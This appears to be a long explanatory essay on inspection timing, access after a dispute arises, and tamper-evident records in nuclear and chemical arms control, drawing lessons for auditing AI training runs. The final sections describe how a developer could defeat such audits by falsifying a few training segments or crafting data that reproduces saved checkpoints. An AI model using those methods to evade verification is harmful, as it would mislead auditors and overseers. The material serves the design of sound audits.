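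If the three visits are instead fixed at four months apart, an operator can commit the violation just after one of them. Evidence that lasts three months will be gone a month before the next visit, so inspectors have no chance of catching the violation. If the evidence lasts five months, inspectors are certain to find it at the next visit. A predictable schedule is therefore good enough only when the evidence outlasts the longest gap between visits.

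If inspectors give too much notice, the operator can remove the evidence before they arrive. Suppose removal takes three days. With 24 hours' notice, the operator can't finish in time, and the chance of catching it stays at 62%. With a week's notice, it can finish, so L and the chance of catching it are both effectively zero, however many visits the inspectors make.

Inspectors rarely know how long a cleanup would take, but they can use a rough probability. If they think there is a 40% chance that the operator could finish within the notice period, the 62% falls to about 37% (0.62 × 0.6). This reduction applies only to evidence that somebody can remove. An operator with a week's notice can do little to change the boron in a reactor's graphite, but a company can delete log files in minutes. For digital records, even two hours' notice is too long unless deletion stops before the notice goes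 out or an outsider already holds a copy.

### When the operator watches the inspector

The formula assumes that the violator doesn't adjust to the visits as they happen. A real operator can count them, and may stop worrying about being caught once the inspectors have used up their allowed visits for the year. Mathematicians study this problem as an *inspection game*, in which each side chooses its best strategy knowing that the other will do the same.

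Melvin Dresher solved an early version for arms control at the RAND Corporation in 1962. The inspector has m inspections to use over n periods, and the operator may violate the rules once or not at all. The operator sees each inspection as it happens. An inspection always catches a violation in the same period, but can't detect an earlier one, so evidence lasts for one period. The inspector scores 1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if the operator complies. If both sides play as well as possible, the inspector's average score is:

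V(n, m) = −C(n−1, m) / [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)]

For 12 months and 3 inspections, this is −165/299, or about −0.55. To achieve it, the inspector visits in the first month with a probability of 22% and recalculates that probability each month from the months and inspections remaining. An operator determined to violate then faces at least a 22% chance of being caught, whatever month it chooses. The simple formula gave 25%, so the operator gains less than three percentage points by watching, far less than it would gain by learning the dates in advance.

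Inspectors can, however, publish the odds of an inspection. In *Recursive Inspection Games* (2016), Bernhard von Stengel extended the analysis to repeated violations and to violations that differ in value. Building on work by Michael Maschler in 1966, he also showed that if an inspector publicly commits to a random schedule, the operator's best response is to obey the rules for as long as any inspections remain. This assumes that the operator believes the commitment and that both sides prefer compliance to a detected violation.

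Random dates are not always better than evenly spaced ones, though. In *Playing for Time* (2005), Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty consider an operator who benefits from every extra day before a violation is detected. In the simplest version, evidence remains until the next visit, inspectors never overlook it, and there is a final check at the end of the year. If the operator can watch the visits and choose when to start a violation, evenly spaced dates are as good as random ones. With three evenly spaced visits and the final check, no violation can run for more than three months. Delaying a visit gives more time to an operator who has already started, while moving it earlier gives a longer undisturbed period to one who waits until the visit is over.

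These results differ because some evidence lasts longer than other evidence. Missing plutonium stays missing unless somebody replaces it, so regular stocktaking suits it. Plutonium borrowed from another plant may be returned within days, so a surprise visit is more likely to expose it. A testing window before an AI model's release leaves little room for random dates, because the company's release plans determine its timing.

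### What short notice costs

Surprise visits are hard on plant operators. Under the standard agreement, IAEA inspectors must avoid delaying a facility's operation or affecting its safety. They can't operate equipment or order staff to do so, and have to ask the operator instead. If they arrive during a delicate procedure, they may have to wait until it ends. Some checks also need preparation, because an operator can't count everything in a running process at two hours' notice without interrupting it.

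Site staff also need time to prepare to protect secrets during managed access. If they have to hurry, they may expose a secret, or cover so much that inspectors can't do their work. The model additional protocol, reprinted by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), restates the agency's duty to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. It is safer for both sides to agree in advance on what staff may cover, and the protocol lets a state identify places where it may want managed access.

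Domestic law can use up part of the notice period. In the United States, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS) asks a site for its consent before the IAEA enters under the additional protocol. If the site doesn't consent within four hours, the bureau seeks an administrative warrant. It can also send a team to help the site prepare, but warns that the team may not be available with only 24 hours' notice.

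Staff may also be away. If the only person who can open a store or explain a set of records is on holiday, the inspectors learn nothing and can't tell whether the absence is genuine. The standard agreement lets a state send escorts with inspectors, provided the escorts don't delay or impede the inspectors' work. An access agreement could address absences more directly by requiring a trained deputy to be on call for each important room and system.

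Different parts of an inspection need different amounts of notice. Interviews and stocktaking can usually wait a few days, but inspectors need to secure records that somebody could delete right away. In an AI audit, the company could immediately suspend deletion and give an outsider copies of the relevant logs, then take a day or two to find the engineers who can explain them.

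## Providing for access after a question arises

Routine visits cover the places and activities that both sides foresaw. If something looks wrong at an undeclared building, or a week after inspectors have left, the inspectors need a way to request further access. The standard nuclear safeguards agreement sets no deadline for meeting such a request. The chemical weapons treaty sets a deadline measured in hours, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran allowed 24 days.

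### North Korea's two waste sites

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement came into force only in April 1992. On 4 May, it gave the IAEA its first inventory of nuclear material. North Korea said it had separated plutonium from used reactor fuel only once, in 1990, at a plant in Yongbyon called the Radiochemical Laboratory.

Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the waste from separating it. By July the results no longer matched North Korea's declaration. The IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993) describes two mismatches, one between the plutonium and the history North Korea gave for the fuel, and the other between the plutonium and the waste.

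Laboratories can make comparisons like these partly because they can date plutonium samples. One isotope, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, so the amount that has since built up indicates when the plutonium was separated. If samples from a supposedly single batch have different separation dates, the operator must have separated plutonium more than once.

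The IAEA could not tell whether North Korea was hiding grams or kilograms of plutonium. The difference mattered because about 8 kg is enough for a bomb. Samples of older waste could have narrowed the range. According to a United Nations account, the United States gave the IAEA satellite images of two undeclared structures of the type used to store such waste. North Korea had disguised them with planted trees and other camouflage.

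| Date | What happened | Days from the formal request |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September 1992 | IAEA officials briefly visit one site and see a one-storey building under military control. They later learn of a level below ground | −148 |
| 1 December 1992 | The IAEA finishes explaining its concerns in detail to North Korea's atomic energy minister | −70 |
| 9 January 1993 | The IAEA signals that it may use its power of special inspection | −31 |
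| 9 February 1993 | It formally requests access to both sites, samples and operating records | 0 |
| 25 February 1993 | The IAEA's Board of Governors calls access "essential and urgent" and asks for a report within a month | 16 |
| 12 March 1993 | North Korea announces that it will leave the treaty | 31 |
| 1 April 1993 | The Board finds North Korea in non-compliance and reports it to the Security Council | 51 |

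North Korea objected that the sites were military and that the IAEA had relied on another country's intelligence. The agency replied that military status did not exempt a site, and that its own samples had raised the doubts. In April the IAEA offered, without success, to consider arrangements to protect the military aspects of the sites.

Inspectors needed North Korea's consent to enter the two sites, so the dispute went to the Board. The Board could call on North Korea to act without delay if it considered access essential and urgent. The agreement contained no timetable, so the Board set one of one month, but had no way to enforce it.

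Leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, one day before it would have taken effect, according to WISE International, an anti-nuclear group. In January 1994 the British minister Douglas Hogg told Parliament that North Korea was still refusing to admit inspectors to the two sites (Hansard 1994).

The special inspection procedure therefore led to a formal finding in 51 days, which gave other governments grounds to act, but it never produced a sample. Reprocessing waste stays radioactive for decades, so inspectors admitted a year late could still have learned a good deal from it, unless North Korea had moved it.

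### The reactor fuel unloaded in 1994

The IAEA could also check North Korea's account by examining the fuel still inside the small reactor at Yongbyon. North Korea maintained that nearly all of it was the original fuel, in use since 1986. American officials suspected that the operators had replaced the whole load during a long shutdown in 1989, which would have given them thousands of used fuel rods from which to extract plutonium.

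Inspectors could test this by measuring radiation from the rods. Caesium-137, for example, builds up as uranium atoms split, and has a half-life of about 30 years. Rods that had been in the reactor since 1986 should contain more of it than rods loaded in 1989. But rods near the middle of a reactor absorb more neutrons than rods near the edge, so a newer rod from the middle could resemble an older one from the edge. To interpret a reading, inspectors had to know where in the reactor the rod had been. The IAEA wanted to choose about 300 rods from known positions and keep them apart for measurement.

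North Korea began unloading the reactor in May 1994 without agreeing to this. Inspectors who reached Yongbyon that month could confirm that the work was under way, but could not select and secure the rods they needed. The operators removed about 8,000 rods within weeks and stored them in a way that made it impossible to tell where each had been in the reactor. In early June Hans Blix, the IAEA's director general, told the Security Council that the rods could no longer be used to reconstruct the reactor's history.

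The rods still existed and their caesium had hardly decayed, but North Korea had destroyed the information about where each one came from. Without it, the readings could not settle how much plutonium the country had made. This evidence lasted only until the next refuelling, a routine operation that needs no justification, although an estimate based on half-lives would have given it decades.

The reactor's graphite still held a record of total plutonium production, and inspectors could in principle have sampled it instead, but they would have needed North Korea's permission. The reactor ran again from 2003, so a measurement today would mix later production with the disputed amount.

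In October 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed that North Korea would freeze the reactor in exchange for two new ones. Under the terms listed by NTI, a nuclear security organisation, North Korea had to comply fully with its safeguards agreement only after a significant part of the new reactor project was complete. The arrangement collapsed before then, and the IAEA never sampled the two waste sites. The United States had agreed to wait for an answer about North Korea's past nuclear activities in return for an immediate stop to plutonium production. The exchange was defensible, but it left the original question open.

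### The chemical weapons treaty's clock

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, takes most of these decisions away from the suspected state. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, declared or not. Article IX, reproduced in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, gives the treaty's Executive Council 12 hours to stop a request it considers frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Stopping a request takes a vote of three-quarters of all Council members, and neither the requesting nor the suspected state can vote.

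Under Part X of the Verification Annex, published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site as *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, most deadlines run from the inspection team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport.

| Hours after arrival | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| −12 | The suspected state has learned which site the inspectors want to see |
| 12 | The host has begun recording vehicles that leave the site |
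| 24 | The host has accepted the requested perimeter or proposed another that contains all of it |
| 36 | The host has brought the inspectors to the perimeter, where they start watching the exits themselves |
| 108 | The host has let the inspectors in |
| 192 | Inspectors who entered at hour 108 have used their maximum stay of 84 hours, unless the host agrees to more |

*Latest times for an undeclared site.*

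The 108 hours consist of 36 for reaching the site and up to 72 for negotiating the perimeter. If the negotiators still disagree after that, the host's version becomes final, but inspectors may still enter the area they originally requested. With the minimum notice, the host can have up to 120 hours, or five days, before inspectors enter. At most declared chemical plants, inspectors must reach the perimeter within 24 hours, and any briefing and discussion there can last only three more hours.

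A host that proposes a wider perimeter can keep inspectors further from a sensitive building during the negotiations, and it also gets more places to hide things. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, reports that 28 experts from eight countries found this problem, among others, when they worked through a fictional inspection. The inspectors in that exercise would have had to choose between searching a larger area and spending more time arguing about the perimeter.

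The request must name the country, the type and size of the site, and the suspected violation, although the exact location can be given later. A guilty government that learns of the request early may easily guess which site is meant. The requesting state may also have asked for an explanation first, as the treaty encourages, and the suspected state has up to ten days to answer. That exchange can give the suspected state far more warning than the 12 hours in the annex.

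Travel can add further delay. The fictional case needed about 30 inspectors, but the two airlines flying there each had only ten free seats a day. Tucker's experts recommended sending a small advance team, with enough people to watch every entrance plus one more. The host could still insist that this team wait at the airport for the other inspectors.

### Watching the exits

The treaty addresses removal during the wait through exit monitoring. The host must record departing vehicles from 12 hours after the team's arrival. The host can use traffic logs, photographs or video, or let inspectors do the recording. Inspectors take over once they reach the perimeter. They may also take air, soil and wastewater samples in a strip up to 50 metres wide around it, which could reveal that someone is washing chemicals down the drains.

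With the minimum notice, 24 hours can pass before anyone has to watch the exits, so a truck full of equipment could leave on the first day without appearing in any record. Inspectors may not start watching the exits until 48 hours have passed, and Tucker reports that the OPCW considered the host's own monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility".

Even after the inspectors take over, they may search departing vehicles only under managed access, and may not search people or their personal cars at all. In one trial at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left during a shift change while the inspection was under way. The inspectors concentrated on tankers and trucks carrying drums, and anyone could have carried papers out in a car.

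Exit monitoring is therefore reasonably good at keeping reactors, drums and munitions on a site, but it is poor at keeping documents there and cannot stop someone inside from burning paper or erasing a disk. The host may also remove sensitive papers from offices and log off computers to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It then has to make every reasonable effort to show that what it withheld is irrelevant, but inspectors may struggle to test that explanation. According to Tucker, the OPCW did not recruit computer forensics specialists in 2002.

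As with the sarin in Ghouta, chemical evidence at a production site would probably survive five days better than the paperwork would. But the OPCW thought a team could realistically collect and analyse only about five to seven samples on site, and would have to take them at least 48 hours before the inspection ended to be sure of having results before leaving.

### Why no state has asked

No state is known to have requested a challenge inspection in almost three decades, so the timetable has never been tested on a host with something to hide. Several states have rehearsed these inspections, including Britain, the United States, India and Brazil, but Tucker notes that the trials used teams of about ten, far fewer than a large site would need.

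One explanation is that the procedure deters violations. Governments that believe inspectors could arrive within days may decide not to build a secret plant. Arms Control Wonk's *Monitoring Provisions of the Iran Agreement* (2015) credits the treaty's norms with keeping the number of violators low, even though nobody had used the procedure. The absence of requests cannot confirm this, because there would also be no requests if everyone considered the procedure useless.

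Cases where one member openly accused another are more informative. By 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violating the treaty, and Cuba had accused the United States over its base at Guantanamo Bay. Neither accuser asked for an inspection. Syria joined in 2013, and for years afterwards its government was accused of using chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden 2020) argues that a member should have requested one after the attack on Douma in 2018. An OPCW fact-finding mission did go to Douma, so governments had another way to get some of the evidence.

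Political consequences seem to explain why these accusers held back, and deterrence can't. A request is a public accusation against a government whose cooperation the accuser may need elsewhere. Tucker adds that the accuser may have to reveal intelligence sources, and that the accused may respond by demanding an inspection of its own. Britain's trials suggested that inspectors could get some access to even the most sensitive building, but only after careful preparation, so a government has reason to dislike a retaliatory visit.

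Fear of a false alarm adds to this. If inspectors find nothing, the suspected state can claim that they cleared it, even if it removed the evidence. Under Article IX, the Executive Council reviews whether the requester abused its right to request an inspection, and may consider making the requester pay some of the cost. This discourages malicious requests, but may also discourage a cautious government with good but incomplete evidence.

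Some of the officials and analysts Tucker describes feared that the procedure would lose its deterrent value if nobody used it. They had a point, because each accusation made without a request for an inspection makes the next request look more unusual, and so more hostile.

### Fourteen, seven and three days

The 2015 deal between Iran, six world powers and the European Union limited Iran's nuclear programme in exchange for relief from sanctions. An outline announced that April would have required Iran to let the IAEA investigate suspicious sites, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Delayed Inspections* recalls. Some American officials spoke of access "anywhere, anytime". The final text, attached to the UN Security Council's *UNSC Res 2231* of July 2015, contains a slower procedure for undeclared sites:

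1. The IAEA tells Iran why it is concerned and asks for an explanation. No deadline applies.
2. If the explanation does not satisfy the IAEA, it requests access in writing and gives its reasons. Iran may offer another way to settle the matter, and the two have 14 days from the request to agree.
3. If they fail, a Joint Commission of the deal's members has up to 7 days to advise on a solution, by consensus or by at least five votes out of eight.
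4. Iran has 3 more days to carry it out.

The United States, Britain, France, Germany and the European Union could supply the five votes without Russia, China or Iran. But Alterman pointed out in *JCPOA Provisions for Access to Suspect Sites* that Iran needed only three partners to block an inspection, and that only the IAEA could start the procedure. A government with strong intelligence therefore had to persuade the agency first. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) observed that the Commission could only "advise" on the necessary means, which suggested that the powers would not themselves decide what Iran must do.

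Alterman also notes that the 24 days did not include the time for questions and answers before the formal request. Iran could not stall forever without breaking its promise to act in good faith, but it could ask for clarification or say it needed to gather experts and documents. If a member of the deal suspected stalling, it could skip the inspection procedure and begin the general dispute process. That process took another 30 to 35 days and could end with the member leaving the deal, which few governments would do over one building.

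### Which evidence could disappear in 24 days

The US energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, a nuclear physicist, defended the procedure on technical grounds. In remarks reported by the Washington Free Beacon's *Ex-IAEA Leader*, he said that inspectors would still find evidence of nuclear activity even if Iran painted the floors. Defenders of the deal also compared it with the earlier rules, which set no time limit on disputes over access. The lack of a limit mattered a great deal in the case of North Korea.

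Two former inspectors disagreed about the evidence. Olli Heinonen, who had been in charge of IAEA safeguards, accepted that 24 days was short enough for a big installation, but he thought the delay would reduce the chance of detection most at small, undeclared sites. The Washington Examiner's *Former Nuclear Inspector*, an article against the deal, cites his estimate that the equipment for assembling a bomb's parts would fit into 239 square yards (about 200 square metres).

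David Albright, a former inspector in Iraq, gave high-explosive experiments and a small centrifuge factory as examples of what Iran might clear away before inspectors arrived, according to a *New York Times* report quoted in Hot Air's *24-day period for nuke inspections in Iran deal is challenged* (2015). Despite this objection, he told the US Senate that August that he and his institute were neutral on whether to support the deal (Albright, *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA)*, 2015).

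The defenders were right that a cleanup crew can't be sure of removing every uranium particle. But the critics were right about other work the deal banned, which need not involve any nuclear material, including computer models of nuclear explosions, certain detonation systems, and high-speed cameras for studying explosives. Someone could do that work without leaving any uranium for inspectors to find.

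| Evidence | Rough time to remove it | Whose view it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Computer models of a nuclear explosion | Minutes | The critics', though a one-day limit would be too slow as well |
| Papers, cameras and detonators | Hours to days | The critics' |
| A small workshop making centrifuge parts, before any uranium arrives | Days to weeks | The critics' |
| Equipment for explosives tests | Days to weeks, though a test using uranium may leave particles | The critics', unless the test used uranium |
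| Uranium particles in a building or its soil | Often impossible to remove completely | The defenders' |
| A large enrichment plant | Months | The defenders' |

*The times are estimates for a determined state with enough staff and vehicles.*

A deadline of one day instead of 24 would have helped only with the evidence in the middle of this table, which takes more than one day but less than 24 to remove. Inspectors would probably have found uranium particles under either deadline and lost the computer files under both. The argument over the 24 days was in effect about workshops and test equipment, which a small weapons team would need.

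Nobody is known to have taken the procedure through its full 24 days, so neither side's prediction was directly tested. When the IAEA sought access to two other undeclared sites in January 2020, it used the additional protocol, which sets no deadline for resolving a refusal. Iran let inspectors in about seven months later, and their samples still contained uranium particles. This supports Moniz's prediction about uranium but doesn't show what else the sites had once contained. The same problem arose at Parchin, a military site where the IAEA suspected explosives tests.

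### What a request gives away

A party that receives a request for access learns that it is under suspicion, and often which location is suspected. The IAEA spent months explaining its concerns to North Korea before it formally requested access. A party needs those details to clear up a misunderstanding, but if it is guilty, it can use them to decide what to clean up first. The chemical weapons treaty reduces this warning by letting the requesting state withhold the exact location until 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. That state's observer can also give the inspectors further intelligence in confidence.

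Requesters also have to justify their request to a body that can block it, and the voting rule determines how much persuasion they need. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote against it, so an absent member in effect helps the inspectors. Under the Iran deal, five members had to vote in favour, so an absent member helped Iran. The nuclear test ban treaty likewise requires votes in favour, at least 30. Many governments in all these bodies would rather not take sides, so it matters whether an inspection goes ahead by default.

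Slow access and reluctant requesters make each other worse. Let p be the probability that a violation took place, and q the chance that an inspection would prove it if it had. Let B be the benefit of proving a violation and C the cost of a request that proves nothing, with staying silent counted as zero. A request is worthwhile if:

p × q > C / (B + C)

Suppose a failed request hurts the requester half as much as a successful one helps. A request is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one-third. A requester who is 70% sure of a violation, and expects a 60% chance of proving it if it occurred, has a 42% chance of success and should ask. If a longer delay cuts the chance of proof to 40%, the chance of success falls to 28%, and the requester is better off not asking. The numbers are invented, but they show how a slow procedure can go unused even when the suspicion is well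 founded.

Access terms for an AI company can reduce this problem if a request automatically suspends deletion, before the two sides argue about whether the request was justified and what the auditor may see. The Iran deal required no such freeze during its 24 days, whereas New START halted movements out of a missile base once it was chosen for inspection. Holding files for a few extra weeks is a small burden and reveals nothing by itself, so the auditor should need far less justification for a hold than for access.

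The hold should cover ordinary operations as well as deliberate deletion. A company that retrains a model, moves its logs to a new system or shuts down a test environment could lose the record of the order of events, much as North Korea lost the record of its fuel rods' positions. If the company has to make such a change for safety or to keep a service running, it could first record the existing arrangement with the auditor present.

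Auditors could also be allowed a small number of requests each year without giving a reason. A company could not then treat every request as an accusation, and an auditor with a real suspicion could make a request without revealing it. Auditors would need enough of these requests to use some when they suspected nothing, because if they saved them all for emergencies, a request would soon signal suspicion again.

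## Keeping records that can be checked later

An inspector who arrives months after an event needs records made at the time. The inspected party usually controls those records, so the inspector also needs to know whether it changed or omitted anything. The IAEA uses seals and cameras for this. AI auditors can use digital fingerprints in much the same way, but would face some of the same problems.

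### How seals and cameras carry a count forward

Suppose an inspector counts the fuel rods in a store in March, seals the door, and returns in September. A second count would show what is there that day, but the operator could have taken rods out in May and put them back in August. If the seal is intact, the inspector has continuity of knowledge and can treat the March count as still valid. Once continuity is lost, inspectors have to measure everything again, and they can't measure anything the operator has used up or moved to an unknown place.

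The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* describes several kinds of seal. The most common is a metal cap with unique markings on its inner surfaces, which the agency records before issuing the seal. At the next visit, inspectors fit a new seal and take the old one to headquarters to check its markings against the record. Electronic seals send pulses of light through a loop of optical fibre and log the time and length of every opening. Staff can therefore open a door for legitimate work, and inspectors can later compare the log with what the operator declared.

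IAEA cameras take still pictures at intervals from one second to ten minutes or more. The interval depends on how quickly somebody could do something suspicious. Moving material out of a storage area may require a crane, so a camera there can take pictures less often than one in an enrichment plant. The cameras encrypt their data and sit in housings that reveal tampering.

In 2023 the IAEA verified 26,000 seals, maintained 1,376 cameras and monitored 165 facilities by remote data transmission. Remote transmission protects the record best, because later events at the plant can't destroy a picture that has already reached the IAEA in Vienna. Pictures taken in Iran lacked this protection from February 2021, when they began to be kept in the country.

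### Fifteen months of recordings in Iran

Under the 2015 deal, the IAEA monitored the workshops where Iran made rotor tubes and bellows, which are parts of the spinning core of a centrifuge. If inspectors know how many rotors a state has made, they can work out how many centrifuges it might have hidden. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped applying it. Iran ended these checks on 23 February 2021, but two days earlier it had agreed with the IAEA that the cameras would keep running for up to three months. Iran would hold the recordings under seal, and the IAEA would see them only if Iran returned to the deal.

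The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021) describes how the terms soon became uncertain. On 24 May, Iran and the IAEA agreed to extend the arrangement by one month. Four days later, Iran wrote that it had decided not to extend it, but would keep the data for up to a month. When that month ended, Iran stopped answering the agency's letters on the subject, and the IAEA heard only informally that the cameras were still running.

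Inspectors need to visit cameras that don't transmit their data at least every three months, and in Iran that deadline passed around 24 August 2021. The IAEA reported on 26 September that inspectors had serviced the equipment, about four weeks late, at every site except a workshop in Karaj. They replaced the storage media, which remained in Iran under IAEA and Iranian seals.

On 23 June 2021, an apparent sabotage attack, which Iran blames on Israel, damaged the Karaj workshop. Iran took down the IAEA's four cameras and did not let inspectors examine them until 4 September. One camera was in pieces, and its storage medium and recording unit were missing, so inspectors could not examine the seals on them. Tasnim News Agency's *Official Rejects IAEA’s Account of Camera Memory at Iran’s Nuclear Site* reports that an unnamed Iranian official said the attack had destroyed the storage device. Arms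 Control Today's *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* reports that Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, doubted that it had simply vanished.

The missing unit probably held only about a month of pictures, since the previous service had been around 24 May. A longer gap followed because inspectors could not reinstall cameras at Karaj until the end of December, so nobody recorded the workshop's activity for about six months. In January 2022 Iran moved the work to Esfahan, and in March the IAEA reported that it had put cameras in the new workshop. The cameras were running, but the IAEA did not have their data, so it could not tell whether production there had begun.

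In June 2022 the IAEA's board censured Iran, and Iran demanded that the agency remove its equipment. Inspectors took out 27 cameras and two other monitors between 9 and 11 June. The agency's statements about what it could still establish became steadily weaker.

| Date of IAEA report | Situation | What the agency said |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Storage unit missing at Karaj; other cameras overdue for service | It could not at that point recover continuity of knowledge of what the Karaj cameras had recorded |
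| 9 June 2022 | Karaj data lost; removal of cameras under way | It could not recover the full record of rotor and bellows production since February 2021. It might still check whether Iran's declarations were consistent with the data, if cameras returned within three to four weeks |
| September 2022 | More than 12 weeks without cameras | It would need all of Iran's records, extra inspections, and proof that the stored data were complete. Even then it would face "considerable challenges" in confirming the stocks of centrifuges and heavy water |
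| September 2025 | More than three years after the removal | It would not be able to restore its knowledge of the production and stocks of centrifuges, rotors, bellows, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate |

The estimate of three to four weeks comes from the IAEA's *Iran Turns off Twenty-Seven Cameras* (2022), and the later assessments come from the agency's September 2022 and September 2025 reports to its board. Inspectors still visited Iran's declared enrichment plants and measured uranium there throughout this period. It was only after the attacks of June 2025 that the agency also lost track of the uranium stocks.

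The arrangement was still better than switching the cameras off. A full reconstruction remained possible until the loss at Karaj in June 2021, and for another year the IAEA could still hope to check Iran's declarations against the remaining recordings. But Iran could prevent that check at any time. Iran objected to the IAEA seeing the recordings while Iran was not applying the deal. A sealed copy in a third country would have met that objection and protected the recordings from a fire or from Iran changing its mind. A late handover would also have left the IAEA with a large backlog to review, which The Cipher Brief (2022) put at about a year and a half of video.

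### The digital version, step by step

An AI company can make a record that outsiders can check later without showing them its contents at the time. For a training run, the procedure has five steps:

1. **Record the event.** The developer divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint at the start and end of each one. It also saves the data used, the software, the settings and the *optimizer state*, a set of running figures needed to resume training from that point.
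2. **Fingerprint each file.** A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, typically 256 bits long. Changing a single character produces a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same one.
3. **Lodge the fingerprint with an outsider.** The outsider notes the time of receipt. This is the hash commitment. The outsider can't work back from the number to the file, although it could guess a very short or predictable file and test the guess. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing prevents that.
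4. **Keep the file.** The outsider holds only the fingerprint, so if the developer deletes the file, nobody can recover it.
5. **Let an inspector choose samples and recompute them.** The developer hands over the chosen segments, and the inspector confirms that they match the fingerprints. The inspector then loads each starting checkpoint, repeats the training steps and compares the result with the saved end of the segment.

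The same steps work for an agent's transcript, except that the inspector would compare it with other records, such as the logs of the computers the agent contacted.

A developer with 10,000 segments can lodge one number instead of 10,000 fingerprints. It combines the fingerprints in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats the process with the results until one number remains, forming a structure called a Merkle tree. To prove later that a segment was in the original set, the developer supplies 14 other fingerprints from the tree, and the inspector recalculates the final number and checks that it matches the one lodged.

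The developer must submit the fingerprints before anyone chooses which segments to check. Otherwise, it could prepare accurate files for the chosen segments and falsify the rest. *SciCheck* (2026), a system in which scientists check each other's training runs, picks the segments using a random number that doesn't exist until after the fingerprints are submitted, such as one derived from the next entry in a public ledger. Similarly, New START inspectors chose a missile only after the host had declared its warheads.

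### How many segments to check

The formula for random visits also applies here, with segments in place of months. If a developer falsified 1% of 10,000 segments and an inspector checks 300 at random, the inspector will find at least one falsified segment about 95% of the time. Each check has a 99% chance of landing on an unaltered segment, so the chance that all 300 do is about 0.99³⁰⁰, or 5%.

| Falsified segments out of 10,000 | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
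|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 29 |
| 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 10 | 26% | About 2,600 |
| 1 | 3% | 9,500 |

*These figures assume that a check always recognises a false segment.*

Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer that invented much of its record, but it often misses one that hid a single short episode. To use it well, an auditor needs a rough idea of how much of the record a violation would affect. Hiding a training run twice the permitted size would require falsifying much of the record, whereas slipping in one batch of forbidden data might affect only a few segments.

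Checking 300 segments means repeating 3% of the training. If the original run used 10,000 chips for 90 days, the check would occupy 1,000 chips for 27 days, which is more computing power than most auditors have.

Storing checkpoints can cost more than the recomputation. A model with a trillion parameters, at 12 bytes each for the weights and optimizer state, needs 12 terabytes per checkpoint, so 10,000 checkpoints take up 120 petabytes. The developer could store a tenth as many by making the segments between them ten times longer. *OVIG* (2026), which checks training by replaying the steps between saved states, makes this spacing adjustable, since finer checking requires keeping more evidence.

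Longer segments, however, require the inspector to recompute more of the run. If the violation occupies one continuous 1% of the run, only ten of 1,000 long segments are false. To have a 95% chance of finding one, the inspector must recompute about 258 segments, or 26% of the run instead of 3%.

*SciCheck* instead saves storage by having the scientist delete checkpoints during training. At the end of each epoch, or full pass through the training data, the scientist lodges one fingerprint for all the checkpoints from that epoch. The verifier then draws its sample of segments, and the scientist keeps the checkpoints for those segments and deletes the rest. In the example above, 300 segments need at most 600 checkpoints, or about 7 petabytes. Developers of large language models may make only about one pass through much of their data, so the verifier would have to draw samples more than once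 an epoch.

This works for a routine check but would hinder an inspection on request. If a former employee later reports that something happened in the third week of training, there is only a 3% chance that the relevant segment was kept.

### What researchers have built so far

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed re-running saved segments of training so that a developer could prove it had trained a model itself. Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to arms control in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). In his scheme, AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, and the developer would have to produce a training record that accounted for it. Inspectors could then check the developer's files against a piece of evidence from the chip itself.

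*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), by Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud, presents ways to check training records. One test needs no retraining. A model does unusually well for a while on data it has just seen, so an inspector can run a checkpoint on the batches the record lists as most recent. If the model does no better on them than on fresh data, the record is suspect. In experiments, the paper's procedures caught every attack then known from research on Jia's method.

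Those attacks exploit a weakness in recomputation. A developer could train a forbidden model first, then search for innocent-looking data that would lead from each saved checkpoint to the next. An inspector who repeated the calculation would get results that match the checkpoints. Choi and her co-authors make this harder by having the developer commit in advance to the random number that sets the order of the data, which gives the developer less freedom to pick convenient batches. But in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed detecting such specially designed code and data as an open research problem.

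Honest developers can also fail the test, because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000, each 4 disappears in rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,010. AI chips add billions of numbers in an order that can vary with the hardware and software, so even a correct computation may not match bit for bit when an auditor repeats it. Badash, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) warn of this problem in *Hawkeye* and work on reproducing AI chips' rounding on an ordinary processor.

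Other researchers accept small differences between recorded and recomputed results. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), customers recompute parts of a provider's work inside a protected area of a chip. They use hashes to confirm that nobody altered the recorded data, then check that their results match the recorded ones within a tolerance. The provider calculates the hashes itself, but it gains little by lying about them because the recorded outputs still have to follow from the recorded inputs.

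The tolerance must depend on the number of checks. If 1% of honest segments fail, an inspector who checks 300 will see about three failures in an entirely honest run. A looser tolerance produces fewer false alarms but gives a dishonest developer more room to alter results. An access agreement should state how many failures justify a closer look, and let the inspector repeat a failed segment on the original type of chip before accusing anyone.

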